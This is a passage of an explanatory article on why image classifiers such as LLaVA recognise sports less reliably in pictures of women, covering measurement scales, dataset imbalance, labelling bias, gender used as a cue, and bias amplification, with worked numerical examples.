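The gap peaks at 12.4 points, when the women's rate is about 44% and the men's about 56%, and then shrinks, while the ratio of error rates keeps rising. Comparing the second row with the last, one auditor could report that the gap had fallen by more than 80% and another that women's relative disadvantage had grown, even though the odds advantage stayed the same throughout. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on maternal and child health, discusses such opposite trends and recommends treating the two kinds of measure as complementary.

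This curve can't explain the sports result, because LLaVA was already past the peak. Women's success rate rose from 66.7% to 75.7%. If men's odds advantage had stayed at 1.20, their rate would have reached 78.9%, and the gap would have narrowed to 3.2 points. Instead, men reached 84.0%. The test in log odds gives a smaller $p$-value than the test in percentage points because it compares the observed gap of 8.4 points with an expected gap of 3.2 points rather than 4.0.

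The same problem arises with school exams. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, explain that a gap in pass rates is largest when the pass mark is midway between the two groups' typical scores, and shrinks towards zero when the mark is very low or very high. In their example from a US reading test, 67% of white students and 31% of Black students score above the mark for "basic", a gap of 36 percentage points. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, raising the mark until only 10% of white students passed would mean that 1.3% of Black students passed, and the gap would shrink to 9 points even though no student's reading had changed.

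Schools can partly correct for this by converting pass rates into standard deviations (the "probit" scale), which does for bell curves roughly what log odds do in the table above. But Ho and Reardon warn that real scores don't follow such neat curves, and that the converted gaps still vary a lot with the pass mark. Log odds are likewise a convenient scale on which one simple kind of advantage happens to stay constant, not the "true" measure of men's advantage.

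A gap tends to widen and then narrow as the overall level rises, but not in every case. Houweling and colleagues compared rich and poor people's health and health care in 43 low- and middle-income countries. The gap in the share of births with a skilled attendant was small, in percentage points, where almost nobody or almost everybody had one, and large in between. Yet Malawi and Peru both had an overall share of about 55%, and their gaps were 23 and 60 points. The researchers suggest comparing populations with similar overall levels, or checking whether the smaller gap could have been any larger. In the generated sports pictures, men's lead could not have exceeded the women's failure rate of 24.3 points. The actual lead was 8.4 points, about a third of that maximum. In the photographs, the gap was 4.0 points out of a possible 33.3, or about an eighth.

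There is evidence that image classifiers follow curves like these. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several image collections, varying the models' design, settings and length of training. Typically 90% of the training pictures came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on the minority against its accuracy on the majority. The points gathered along a single curve, which the paper calls a "moon shape", rather than scattering across the area below the diagonal.

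Some of the collections contained a misleading cue; in one, cats appeared mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In the collections without such a cue, the curve became a straight line on the probit scale, which means much of the bend came from measuring in percentages. A straight line doesn't show that the advantage was constant, because an advantage that grows or shrinks steadily would also produce one. In the collections with a cue, the curve stayed bent, and over part of its range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

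That last pattern widens the gap on every scale. Liang and colleagues strengthened the cue while keeping the number of training pictures and the sizes of the two groups constant, and the bend became stronger. But the groups in their study were things like vehicles and animals, or cartoons, photographs and sketches, not men and women. The study also compares finished models, so it does not show what happens to one model as its developers improve it.

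### When even the best model has a gap

Even if better tests confirm that the gap grew, it may not be unfair. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, a 2026 paper on clinical risk models, treats gaps between groups only as signs that a model performs differently for them. It argues that fairness also depends on the application, the people affected and the standard one adopts.

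Pfohl and colleagues, most of them at Google, make the most careful version of this argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They consider the best possible model, trained on unlimited, representative data, which always gives the true probability of the label given its inputs. They conclude that even this model will not generally perform equally well for every group. The gaps to expect depend on how the groups differ, so they ask researchers to state their assumptions about those differences before interpreting a gap.

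Two of the differences they define are useful for pictures. Both apply when the label causes the data, as when playing tennis leads to a picture of someone playing tennis. Under *label shift*, the label is more common in one group, but pictures with the same label look alike in both. For example, more of the men's pictures would show sports, but a sports picture would look the same whoever was in it. Under *presentation shift*, the label is equally common in both groups, but the pictures with that label look different. The same share of men's and women's pictures would show sports, but photographers might photograph the women from further away or ask them to stand still.

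If only label shift is present, a model that does not use gender must have the same success rate for men and women. The women's success rate is the chance that the model answers "sports" when shown a random sports picture of a woman, and by assumption such a picture is no different from a sports picture of a man. The false alarm rates must match for the same reason. Other measures can still differ sharply. The table below uses the shares of sports pictures from PHASE and assumes an 80% success rate and a 5% false alarm rate for everyone.

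| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that show sports | 26.9% | 5.1% |
| Success rate for sports | 80% | 80% |
| Pictures classified correctly (sports or not) | 91.0% | 94.2% |
| "Sports" answers that are right | 85.5% | 46.2% |

The model has the same success rate for men and women. It is more accurate for women overall, because most pictures of women don't show sports and it usually labels those pictures correctly. But more than half of the pictures of women that it labels "sports" don't show sports. An auditor could find the model fair, biased against men or biased against women, depending on which row of the table they used. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports similar conflicts in real face recognition systems and warns against relying on a single measure.

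*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that when groups have different distributions of risk, applying the same risk threshold to everyone will usually produce different error rates. A gap in error rates may therefore reflect how many borderline cases each group has more than the quality of the decisions.

Pure label shift is hard to find in photographs of people, because it requires sports pictures of women to look the same as sports pictures of men, and a viewer can usually tell them apart. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the data reveal the group, the best model behaves as if it had been given the group. If sports is more common among men, such a model will require less evidence to label a man's picture as sports, and its success rates for men and women will differ. The reassuring result about label shift therefore mainly describes how image classifiers would behave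 if gender were not visible.

Presentation shift offers no such reassurance, even for a model that does not use gender, as the case of the distant women cyclists showed.

### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison, in which researchers choose a factor that they think explains the gap, then weight the test pictures so that the whole test population has the same mix of that factor as the group in question. If the group still does worse than the weighted population, the factor does not fully explain the gap.

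Differences in distance from the camera can create a gap in accuracy between men and women. Suppose a classifier recognises sports in 90% of close pictures and 50% of distant ones, whoever is in them. If 80% of the men's pictures are close but only 50% of the women's are, its success rate is 82% for men and 70% for women, a gap of 12 points. Weighting the test pictures to an even mix of close and distant ones gives a success rate of 70% for the whole population, the same as for women, so distance explains the entire gap.

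Now suppose that an update raises the success rate on close pictures to 98% and leaves the rate on distant ones unchanged. The overall success rate rises to 88.4% for men and 74% for women, so the gap grows to 14.4 points. At each distance the classifier is still equally accurate for men and women, and the weighted comparison still shows no difference.

*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) applies a simpler version to medical scans. When a model performed differently for two groups of patients, the researchers picked the ten risk factors whose frequency differed most between the groups. For each factor, they compared the groups among patients who had it, then among patients who did not. If the gap persisted in either comparison, they concluded that the factor did not explain it. It would be worth doing the same with the generated sports pictures,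 using the kind of sport, the distance from the camera and whether the person is moving, because 74% of the women in those pictures began as photographs of men.

Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on simulated data and US census records, not on pictures. In the census records, they compared racial and ethnic groups. Differences in people's other characteristics explained much of the gap between them in predicting who earned over $50,000, but less of the gap in predicting who had public health insurance.

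The paper acknowledges that a weighted comparison can't tell whether the model does badly on distant pictures because they are hard or because its developers trained it on too few of them. In both cases the gap disappears after weighting. The difference matters because a shortage of training pictures is a fault that someone could correct, and one would suspect such a shortage in a category that mostly shows men. Some gaps come from the task itself, because one group's cases are uncertain for any model. Others come from having too little data on a small group, or from a type of model that can't represent what distinguishes that group. Only the first kind would remain for the best possible model, and a success rate alone does not show which kind a gap is.

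### The data and the task are choices too

A gap can be unfair even if the best possible model would have it, because "best possible" means best for a particular set of pictures, labels and categories, all of which people chose. In PHASE, for example, somebody decided to separate "dance and music" and "posing" from "sports", so the annotators had to decide where to put ballet, cheerleading and a footballer's team portrait. More of the women's pictures than the men's may be borderline cases like these. Similarly, if photographers stand further away at women's matches, the distance reflects the habits of photographers and the editors who hire them. A developer can't change those habits, but can collect more pictures taken from a distance, use sharper pictures or let the model answer "unsure".

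Pfohl and colleagues accept much of this. Their analysis assumes that accurate prediction for every group serves the aims of fairness and that the data represent the right population without bias. They say nobody should take these assumptions for granted. They also judge fairness by how the model's use affects people, so the same gap can be serious in one product and harmless in another.

Suppose a newspaper uses LLaVA to find the sports pictures in an archive with the same mix as the PHASE photographs, in which women make up 9.3% of the people playing sport. At LLaVA's success rates on the photographs, editors searching for "sports" would find 220 women, making up 8.8% of the people in the results. At its rates on the generated pictures, they would find about 250 women, but the women's share would fall to 8.4%. The rates on the generated pictures are better for an athlete who wants people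 to find her picture, but slightly worse for an editor who wants the results to reflect how many women play sport. For that editor, the relevant scale is the ratio of success rates, on which the gap grew least.

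## How mostly male training images favour men

A collection of training pictures can favour men because few of the pictures show women, which is what people usually mean by "male-dominated". It can also favour men because annotators name the activity less often when a woman is doing it, or because photographers show women in different situations. These problems need different remedies. Collecting more pictures of women with tennis rackets will teach a model little about women playing tennis if annotators label the pictures only "woman" or if the women are just holding the rackets.

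### How many of the pictures show women

The sports photographs in the 2026 experiment came from PHASE. PHASE is a sample of Conceptual Captions, a web collection that developers have used to train many vision-language models. Garcia and colleagues counted 22,491 men and 12,406 women in the sample, so women were 36% of the people with a gender label. Women were fewer than one in ten of the people playing sport.

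*Run Like a Girl!* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) found a milder imbalance in ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs, mostly from Flickr. Women and girls were 48% of the people overall but 30% of those playing sport. According to figures cited in the paper, women were 44% of US college athletes in 2019 and 45% of adults in England who took part in a sports activity in 2020. Both collections therefore underrepresent women in sport.

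Some of the "men" in such counts may be women. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined OpenImages, a large public collection in which many people are too small for anyone to judge their gender. Annotators still labelled these people male 69% of the time, especially on outdoor sports fields and in parks. Such guesses inflate the number of men. They also add tiny, hard-to-recognise figures to the men's group, which could make a model's success rate for men look worse than it is. PHASE has less of this problem because Garcia and colleagues left out very small figures and let workers answer "unsure".

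The largest audit covers LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web pictures that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label 200 million people in it. About 42% were men and 35% were women, and the rest were unclear or shared a box with someone of another gender. This is much closer to balance than PHASE, but the sports pictures may still be unbalanced. The researchers also had a model describe each person, then looked for themes that appeared with one group more often than chance would predict. Hockey, soccer and martial arts were associated with men, and archaeology and traditional music with women. Exceptions included gymnastics, which was associated with Black women, and surfing, which was associated with White women. These associations do not measure what share of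 the sports pictures show women.

The exceptions suggest that "sports" is too broad a category to count as one. In the pictures that Girrbach and colleagues generated from gender-neutral prompts, women appeared in about 2% of football scenes, 7% of scenes set in places like baseball fields, and 83% of scenes showing yoga and similar exercise. A collection could contain equal numbers of sportsmen and sportswomen and still have almost no women playing football. Generated pictures matter here because developers increasingly train new models on them.

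The LAION audit also tested whether the make-up of the training data carries over into models. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in pictures whose captions contained the word with how strongly CLIP associated the word with pictures of women. In a linear fit, the share of women accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures, and for about 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that models learn the gender associations in their training data. It is weaker evidence about success rates, since a model could associate "surfer" with men and still recognise every female surfer.

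### Different names for the same sport

Harrison and colleagues were mainly interested in what people call an athlete. For each photograph in ManyNames, 36 people had typed a name for the person or object inside a box. For one photograph of a woman surfing, 16 people wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer". For one of a man surfing, 6 wrote "man" and 24 wrote "surfer".

The researchers selected photographs for which at least one person had used a gender word ("woman", "girl", "man" or "boy") and at least one had used any of 16 sport-related names, such as "skier" or "tennis player". They then calculated the percentage of answers that named the sport, which averaged 46.2% for 1,219 men and boys and 34.9% for 527 women and girls. In their logistic regression, the odds of a sport-related name were 1.6 times as high for a man or boy as for a woman or girl.

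Harrison and colleagues conclude that people do not think of female athletes as athletes to the same extent as male athletes. That may be right, but the regression included only gender, and the men and women may have played different sports. Five of the 16 names are baseball terms ("baseball player", "batter", "catcher", "pitcher" and "umpire"). If more of the men were playing baseball, which has a name for each role, part of the difference would come from the sport. On the other hand, the selection rule excluded any woman whose sport nobody named, so the study may understate the difference.

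The researchers then examined a model that had learned to reproduce the whole spread of names for each picture, not just the most common one. On 89 test photographs, people had used sport-related names 49.0% of the time for men and 28.2% for women, a difference of 20.8 points. The model gave these names 48.5% of the weight for men and 36.6% for women, a difference of 11.9 points. It reproduced the bias, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified it. The model's smaller difference could easily be due to chance, because only 34 of the photographs showed women.

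The bias could be worse in the many classifiers that learn from a single label per picture, usually the most popular answer. The man in the example would be labelled "surfer" and the woman "woman". The size of this effect can be estimated with a rough calculation, which is not in the paper. If the percentages in ManyNames followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, sport-related names would win a majority for about 42% of the men and 19% of the women. People used such names 1.3 times as often for men, but the training labels would contain them 2.3 times as often. If the classifier can choose only one of "woman" and "surfer", each picture of a female surfer labelled "woman" also teaches it that a woman on a surfboard is not a surfer.

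Biased labels also distort scoring, which can hide a gap. Suppose a test contains images of 100 men and 100 women surfing, but annotators overlook the less obvious cases and label only 90 of the men and 60 of the women "surfer". A model finds 81 of the 90 men and 54 of the 60 women, a success rate of 90% for both, so there appears to be no gender gap. The model also recognises 3 of the 10 overlooked men and 10 of the 40 overlooked women, but the test counts these 13 correct answers as mistakes. Among all the surfers, the model's success rate is 84% for men and 64% for women, a gap of 20 points.

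It is unclear how far this applies to PHASE. Its workers chose an activity from a list, so they could not choose "woman" instead of "sports". But they could choose "posing", and if they did so more readily for a woman with a racket than for a man with one, the labels would have a similar bias.

### Different kinds of picture

Even when the labels are correct, a sports picture of a woman may show less of the sport. Wang and colleagues built REVISE, a tool that searches image collections for such differences. They trained a simple classifier on OpenImages pictures of people in sports uniforms to tell the men's pictures from the women's by the scene. The pictures it sorted most confidently showed men playing outdoor sports such as baseball, and women playing indoors or wearing swimsuits. This method selects the most distinctive pictures rather than typical ones, so it does not show how common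 either kind is.

Counting how many men and women appear in training pictures is not enough, because what they are doing also matters. One study found that men and women appeared with organs about equally often, but the men were usually playing the instrument while the women were often just standing nearby. If the same were true of tennis rackets, women's share of the training pictures would overstate how much a model could learn about women playing tennis. For example, if a collection had 90 sports pictures of men and 10 of women, and 80 of the men but only 5 of the women were playing, women would be 10% of the people but only about 6% of the players.

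Image collections vary in whether women appear smaller or further from the centre than men. In COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, Wang and colleagues found that men filled 27% of the picture on average and women 14%, and that men were closer to the centre. Garcia and colleagues found no large difference in size or position between men and women in PHASE.

Image generators may add differences of their own. When Chakraborty and colleagues requested pictures of men and women in named jobs, the women posed while the men worked. The difference was larger for jobs that few women do, and it did not appear when the request named no job. If the same pattern holds for sports, women would pose most often in pictures of the most male-coded ones, but the study did not include any sports.

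### Why a group's share matters in training

Because average-loss training weights each group by its share of the pictures, it hurts the smaller group when the model has to compromise between them. Imagine a model with a single adjustable number, $\theta$, that does best on men's pictures when $\theta = 0$ and best on women's when $\theta = 1$. Let each group's loss be the squared distance from its best value. If men are in 90% of the pictures, training minimises

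$$R = 0.9\,\theta^2 + 0.1\,(1-\theta)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $\theta = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.01 for men and 0.81 for women. The loss for women is 81 times as large, although there are only nine times as many pictures of men. With equal numbers of pictures, $\theta$ would be 0.5 and both losses would be 0.25.

The shares of men and women in the training pictures would make no difference if one value of $\theta$ suited both groups, or if the model were flexible enough to fit both perfectly. Image classifiers have millions of adjustable numbers and can often fit nearly all their training pictures, so a forced compromise between fitting men and fitting women is probably not the main problem. But a flexible model can still do badly on new pictures of women if it was trained on too few to learn a rule that works for them. The number of pictures of women then matters as well as their share.

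### Adding pictures can widen or narrow the gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe how a group's error falls as its number of training examples, $n$, grows:

$$\text{error} = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \delta .$$

The first term shrinks with more data, and $\delta$ is the error that remains however much data there is. Each group can have its own values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$. In a simple example, the error is $n^{-1/3}$ for both groups, so eight times as many pictures halve it, and the model learns nothing about women from pictures of men, or vice versa. The last column of the table is for a test with eight men for every woman.

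| Training pictures | Men's error | Women's error | Gender gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men, 125 women | 10% | 20% | 10 | 88.9% |
| 8,000 men, 125 women | 5% | 20% | 15 | 93.3% |
| 8,000 men, 1,000 women | 5% | 10% | 5 | 94.4% |

Adding 7,000 pictures of men raises overall accuracy by more than four points and widens the gap by half. Adding 875 pictures of women as well narrows the gap to 5 points, even though the collection still has eight men for every woman. The gap can therefore shrink while the imbalance in the data stays the same. The choice of scale matters here too, because the ratio between the errors is the same in the first row and the last, with women's error twice men's.

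The result depends heavily on assuming that the model learns nothing about one group from pictures of the other. Suppose instead that each picture of a man is worth a fraction $t$ of a picture of a woman when the model learns to recognise women, and vice versa. The 125 pictures of women and 1,000 of men are then worth $125 + 1000t$ pictures of women. If $t$ is 1%, adding 7,000 pictures of men cuts women's error from 19.5% to 17.0% and widens the gap from 9.5 to 12.0 points. Both groups gain, but men gain more, as in the sports result. If $t$ is 10%, the same addition narrows the gap from 6.5 to 5.3 points.

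The turning point is just under 4%, so with this learning curve, adding pictures of men widens the gap only if they are almost useless for recognising women. That seems unlikely for sports as a whole, since a tennis serve looks much the same whoever is serving. It is more plausible where men and women do different sports, because pictures of male footballers may do very little to help a model recognise women's gymnastics.

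Studies disagree on how much a model trained on one group's images learns about another group. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each group, and errors rose in both groups because neither classifier could learn from the other's examples. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports the opposite for photographs of skin. Models did best when each sex had its own training data, and models trained only or mostly on men's pictures were much worse for women. The paper suggests that these models relied on patterns specific to one sex, such as hair density and skin texture. Either result might hold for pictures of sport, and which one does probably depends on the sport.

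### Is the shortage of women the cause?

More data cannot close every gap, because some gaps come from the task or the type of model. Chen and colleagues write the difference between two groups' errors as a sum:

$$\text{gap} = (N_w - N_m) + (B_w - B_m) + (V_w - V_m) .$$

Here $w$ stands for women and $m$ for men. $N$ (noise) is the error of the best possible model, $B$ (bias) is error from a type of model that is too limited, and $V$ (variance) is error from having limited data. Collecting more examples mainly reduces $V$, so a shortage of images of women explains a gap only to the extent that it raises $V$ for women or leads a limited model to fit men instead of women.

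The researchers tried this on three kinds of non-image data. When they predicted book ratings from reviews, the error was larger for books by women, and they estimated that more examples from the less common gender could remove the gap. When they predicted who earned over $50,000, the model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in misses by 40%, but the fitted curves implied that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data and that the gap in false alarms would stay at about 8 points. In predictions of deaths in intensive care, the number of patients in each group did not explain how the groups ranked by error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they were only 3.4% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients.

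Garcia and colleagues used CLIP to match photographs from PHASE to their captions. CLIP did worst on young adults and adults, the two most common age groups, and much better on children and older people. The right caption was among its top ten for 63.1% of pictures of men and 59.1% of pictures of women. When the researchers covered the people with black rectangles, the figures fell to 30.6% and 20.0%, so the gap grew from 4 percentage points to more than 10. Since the gap persists when nobody is visible, it cannot come only from the model having seen too few women, and must come partly from the surroundings or, as Garcia and colleagues suggest, from the captions.

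Face recognition programs score how alike two faces are, and they work well when two pictures of one person score much higher than pictures of two different people. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) found that these two sets of scores were closer together for women in all four of its test collections. In three of the collections, a score threshold that wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different men would wrongly match about one in 10,000 pairs of different women.

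The program had learned from a collection that was only about 27% female, so the shortage of women was an obvious possible cause of the gap in accuracy. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that some researchers expected balanced training data to remove or greatly reduce the gap. To test this, Albiero and colleagues trained two new networks on collections with equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of pictures of each. The women's scores were still closer together in all four test collections, although the difference shrank in one of them. They concluded that training data was not the main reason for women's lower accuracy. A follow-up paper, *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), emphasises the improvement more, describing the same work as showing that the gap gets smaller.

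The experiment shows that equal numbers of male and female training images are not enough to make recognition fair, but it does not measure how much unequal numbers contribute to the unfairness. The new networks had half as many layers as the original program, so any difference in results could come from the balanced images, the smaller network, or both. Comparing each balanced network with an unbalanced one of the same size would have separated the two effects.

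Equal numbers also did not make the pictures of men and women alike, since some of the women wore makeup. When Albiero and colleagues removed test pictures of women wearing makeup, men's advantage in the separation of scores shrank by between 22% and 37% in the three collections where they tried it. Selecting pictures by facial expression helped less, and restricting the angle of the head made little consistent difference. Makeup therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap in those collections, though the researchers list it among the causes that failed to explain the gap because some of the gap remained.

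More recent experiments suggest that the number of training images of each sex does matter. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) removed one sex at a time from the training data of a program that finds faces in photographs, which made the program worse at finding faces of that sex. Removing women narrowed the gap between the sexes, and removing men widened it. The paper suggests that pictures of men may be especially important for learning about faces in general. A simpler explanation is that the program was already better at finding women, in which case any loss for women would narrow the gap.

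Balancing training images has also narrowed gaps in programs that classify faces by gender. Bahiru and Sinshaw (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, built a training collection with equal shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. Compared with the next-best collection, it cut the largest gap in success rates between racial groups by more than half, with minimal loss of overall accuracy. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) describes a method in which a model predicts the gender of unlabelled faces and then trains on equal numbers of each gender. The gender gap fell by 44% and accuracy rose to about 80%, some 6.5 percentage points above the baseline.

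None of these programs had to recognise what a person was doing, and the balanced collections may also have differed from the older ones in picture quality and variety. To isolate the effect of balance in sports pictures, researchers would have to change only how many of the players were women, while keeping the same total number of pictures, mix of sports and share of people actually playing.

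## How gender becomes a cue for the label

A model can learn to treat gender as evidence for a label even when its training collection has as many women as men. If more of the men's pictures show sport, the label "sports" is more likely to be right for a picture of a man than for one of a woman. Training to minimise average loss favours good guesses regardless of which cues the model uses to make them.

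### Why using gender raises accuracy

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pictures of men and women, and 40% of the men's pictures and 10% of the women's show sport. A classifier has to decide whether a new picture shows sport. The strength of the visible evidence, such as a raised racket, is how many times more often it appears in sports pictures than in other pictures. Assume that this is the same for men and women. Bayes' rule then gives

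$$\text{odds of sport} = \text{odds before seeing the evidence} \times \text{strength of the evidence}.$$

A classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it chooses "sports" whenever these odds exceed 1. For a man, the starting odds are 40 to 60, so the evidence must favour sport by more than 1.5 to 1. For a woman, they are 10 to 90, so the evidence must favour sport by more than 9 to 1. A classifier that cannot use gender starts from the overall share of 25%, so its threshold is 3 to 1 for everyone.

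Suppose a picture of a man and a picture of a woman each provide evidence of 4 to 1 for sport. The classifier that uses gender recognises the sport only in the picture of the man, while the one that cannot use gender recognises it in both. With the shares of sports pictures in PHASE (26.9% for men and 5.1% for women), the thresholds would be even further apart, at about 2.7 to 1 for men and 19 to 1 for women.

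The effect on success rates depends on how clear the evidence usually is. The table below assumes that the evidence is a single score that follows a bell curve, and that sports pictures score on average two standard deviations higher than other pictures, or three in the last row.

| Classifier | Men's success rate | Women's success rate | Gender gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
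| Ignores gender | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0 | 87.3% |
| Uses gender | 78.7% | 46.1% | 33 | 88.8% |
| Uses gender, with clearer evidence | 91.4% | 77.9% | 14 | 95.1% |

Using gender raises overall accuracy by 1.5 points but opens a gap of 33 points. Accuracy rises even on pictures of women, from 91.3% to 93.0%, although the classifier misses more of the women who are playing sport. Most pictures of women don't show sport, and the classifier now raises fewer false alarms on those.

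Clearer evidence then narrows the gap, because the starting odds matter less when the picture shows the answer clearly. The two ways of becoming more accurate therefore have opposite effects on the gap. A developer who made both changes at once, going from the first row to the last, would see results improve for both genders but more for men, as happened with LLaVA and sports.

That resemblance doesn't show that LLaVA uses gender in this way. Comparing false alarms for men and women would be a useful check, but Dogan and colleagues did not report them. The classifier in the second row wrongly answers "sports" for 11.5% of the non-sports pictures of men and only 1.8% of those of women, so a model that used gender like this should make many more false alarms on men.

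In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) prove a related result for two labels when the evidence follows bell curves. If the evidence is weak, even the most accurate possible classifier gives the more common label too often. When that label is correct 75% of the time and the average evidence for the two labels differs by half a standard deviation, the classifier gives it almost every time. Any remedy makes the classifier less accurate. The proof concerns a single population, but a classifier that can tell men from women in effect deals with two. For women, the more common label is "not sports".

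### Setting cues

A pitch, a crowd or a team shirt can also serve as a shortcut for "sports", but these are setting cues, which can be present whoever is playing. They can mislead a model because spectators also stand in stadiums and wear team shirts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogues such errors in vision-language models. In one example, a model labels a person walking with ski poles as skiing. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), railway tracks in the background often led CLIP to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object was something else.

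In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured how much such cues matter. For each kind of object, they had GPT-4 list things that often appear with it, then used software to find the photographs with the most and the least sign of each one. LLaVA-v1.6, which belongs to the same family as the LLaVA-NeXT model in the sports experiment, recognised objects in 95.6% of COCO photographs with the cue and 79.6% of those without it. For the newer Qwen3.5, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. The cues also caused false alarms. LLaVA reported absent objects in 21.8% of pictures with the cue and 2.7% of those without it. These differences overstate the effect of a typical cue, because the researchers kept only the most influential one for each object.

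A setting cue works like distance from the camera: it harms women only if it is rarer in their sports pictures. Let $s_m$ and $s_w$ be the shares of men's and women's sports pictures that contain the cue, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the model's success rates with and without it. If those success rates are the same for both genders, then

$$\text{gender gap} = (s_m - s_w)(r_1 - r_0).$$

If the cue is equally common in pictures of women and men, there is no gap, however much the model relies on it. If it is more common in pictures of women, the gap favours women.

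The gap in the 2026 experiment's generated sports pictures was 8.4 points. By the same formula, a cue with a 16-point effect, as the cues had for LLaVA and objects, could explain the whole gap only if the share of men's pictures containing it were 52 points higher than the share of women's. A difference that large seems unlikely for a single cue, but several cues together might explain the gap, as might one that mattered more for sport than the *SpurLens* cues did for objects.

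An improvement that works only on pictures with the cue raises $r_1$ and widens the gap, as the update for close pictures did. But if the model learns to recognise pictures without the cue, such as someone practising a serve in a car park, $r_0$ rises and the gap narrows.

### How much of a photograph reveals gender

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) show in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* why it is difficult to get the single threshold of 3 to 1 by hiding people's gender from the classifier. They trained classifiers to tell pictures of women from pictures of men in COCO, then removed more and more of each picture. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random picture of a woman as more "female" than a random picture of a man, so guessing scores 50%.

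| What the classifier had to go on | AUC in COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The background, with the person blanked out along their outline | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, scaled to one size and centred | 58.0% |
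| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Meister and colleagues think average colour carries information about gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were cues for men, and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears were cues for women. The classifiers also associated small, active figures and athletic scenes with men, and large, still figures with women.

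Gender cues and setting cues therefore overlap. A running pose is good evidence of sport, and in these photographs it is also weak evidence that the person is a man. A classifier that uses the pose is working as intended, and removing the gender information from the pose would also remove some of the information about sport. When the person was fully visible, however, the classifier could confidently identify a woman playing tennis as a woman, so the athletic scene did not override her appearance.

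(Women in these pictures filled 18% of the frame on average and men 13%, the reverse of what the REVISE researchers reported for COCO. The two teams may have selected or measured people differently. Either way, the size of the figure is not a dependable explanation for men's advantage.)

Meister and colleagues also examined a method that learns to erase gender from photographs. It removed about a fifth of the background, which accounted for 77% of the pixels it erased. In a sports picture, the erased area could include the ball. The researchers caution that a visible link between gender and some feature does not by itself make a model perform worse for anyone, because a model trained for another task may never use it.

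Gender is especially easy to predict from the PHASE photographs, which the sports experiment used. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, ran similar tests on PHASE and three other collections, using equal numbers of men and women so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In PHASE, a classifier identified gender 81.3% of the time from a list of detected objects, 68.0% from the photograph shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, and 66.3% from the background alone. All three figures were the highest among the four collections.

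### Bias amplification

A model that uses gender as evidence may link it to the label more strongly than the training data does, which is called bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* introduced the measure that made the idea well known. For cooking, the measure is the share of pictures labeled "cooking" by the model that it also labels as showing a woman, minus women's share of the cooking pictures in the training data. Women's share rose from 67% in the training data to 84% in the model's predictions, an increase of 17 percentage points.

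Across 212 activities, the share of the more common gender rose by 5.0 points on average, and by 7.2 points for the most unbalanced activities. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. The model predicted the activity and the person together, and its design let it learn which people usually go with which activities. A classifier that only names the activity might behave differently.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, point out that this measure doesn't distinguish between two errors. A model may wrongly predict a keyboard because a picture shows a man, or wrongly predict a man because it shows a keyboard. In the COCO results from the 2017 study, the model made the second error. It labelled too many of the people near keyboards as men, which raised men's share of the pictures with keyboards from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. That rise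 could be mistaken for the first error, but the model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of men's pictures, although 0.32% contained one.

Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure each direction separately. For the direction from gender to label, with one activity that is more common among men, their formula reduces to

$$\text{amplification} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(q_m - q_w) - (p_m - p_w)\big],$$

where $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the shares of men's and women's pictures that show the activity, and $q_m$ and $q_w$ are the shares to which the model gives that label. A positive value means amplification, and a negative value means that the model weakens the link.

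In the worked example, the classifier that uses gender applies the label "sports" to 38.4% of the pictures of men and 6.2% of the pictures of women. The true shares are 40% and 10%. Amplification is 1.1 points on the directional measure. It would be 6 points on the 2017 measure, because men appear in 80% of the sports pictures and 86% of the pictures labelled "sports". The classifier that ignores gender scores −5.8 points on the directional measure, so it considerably weakens the link between gender and the label.

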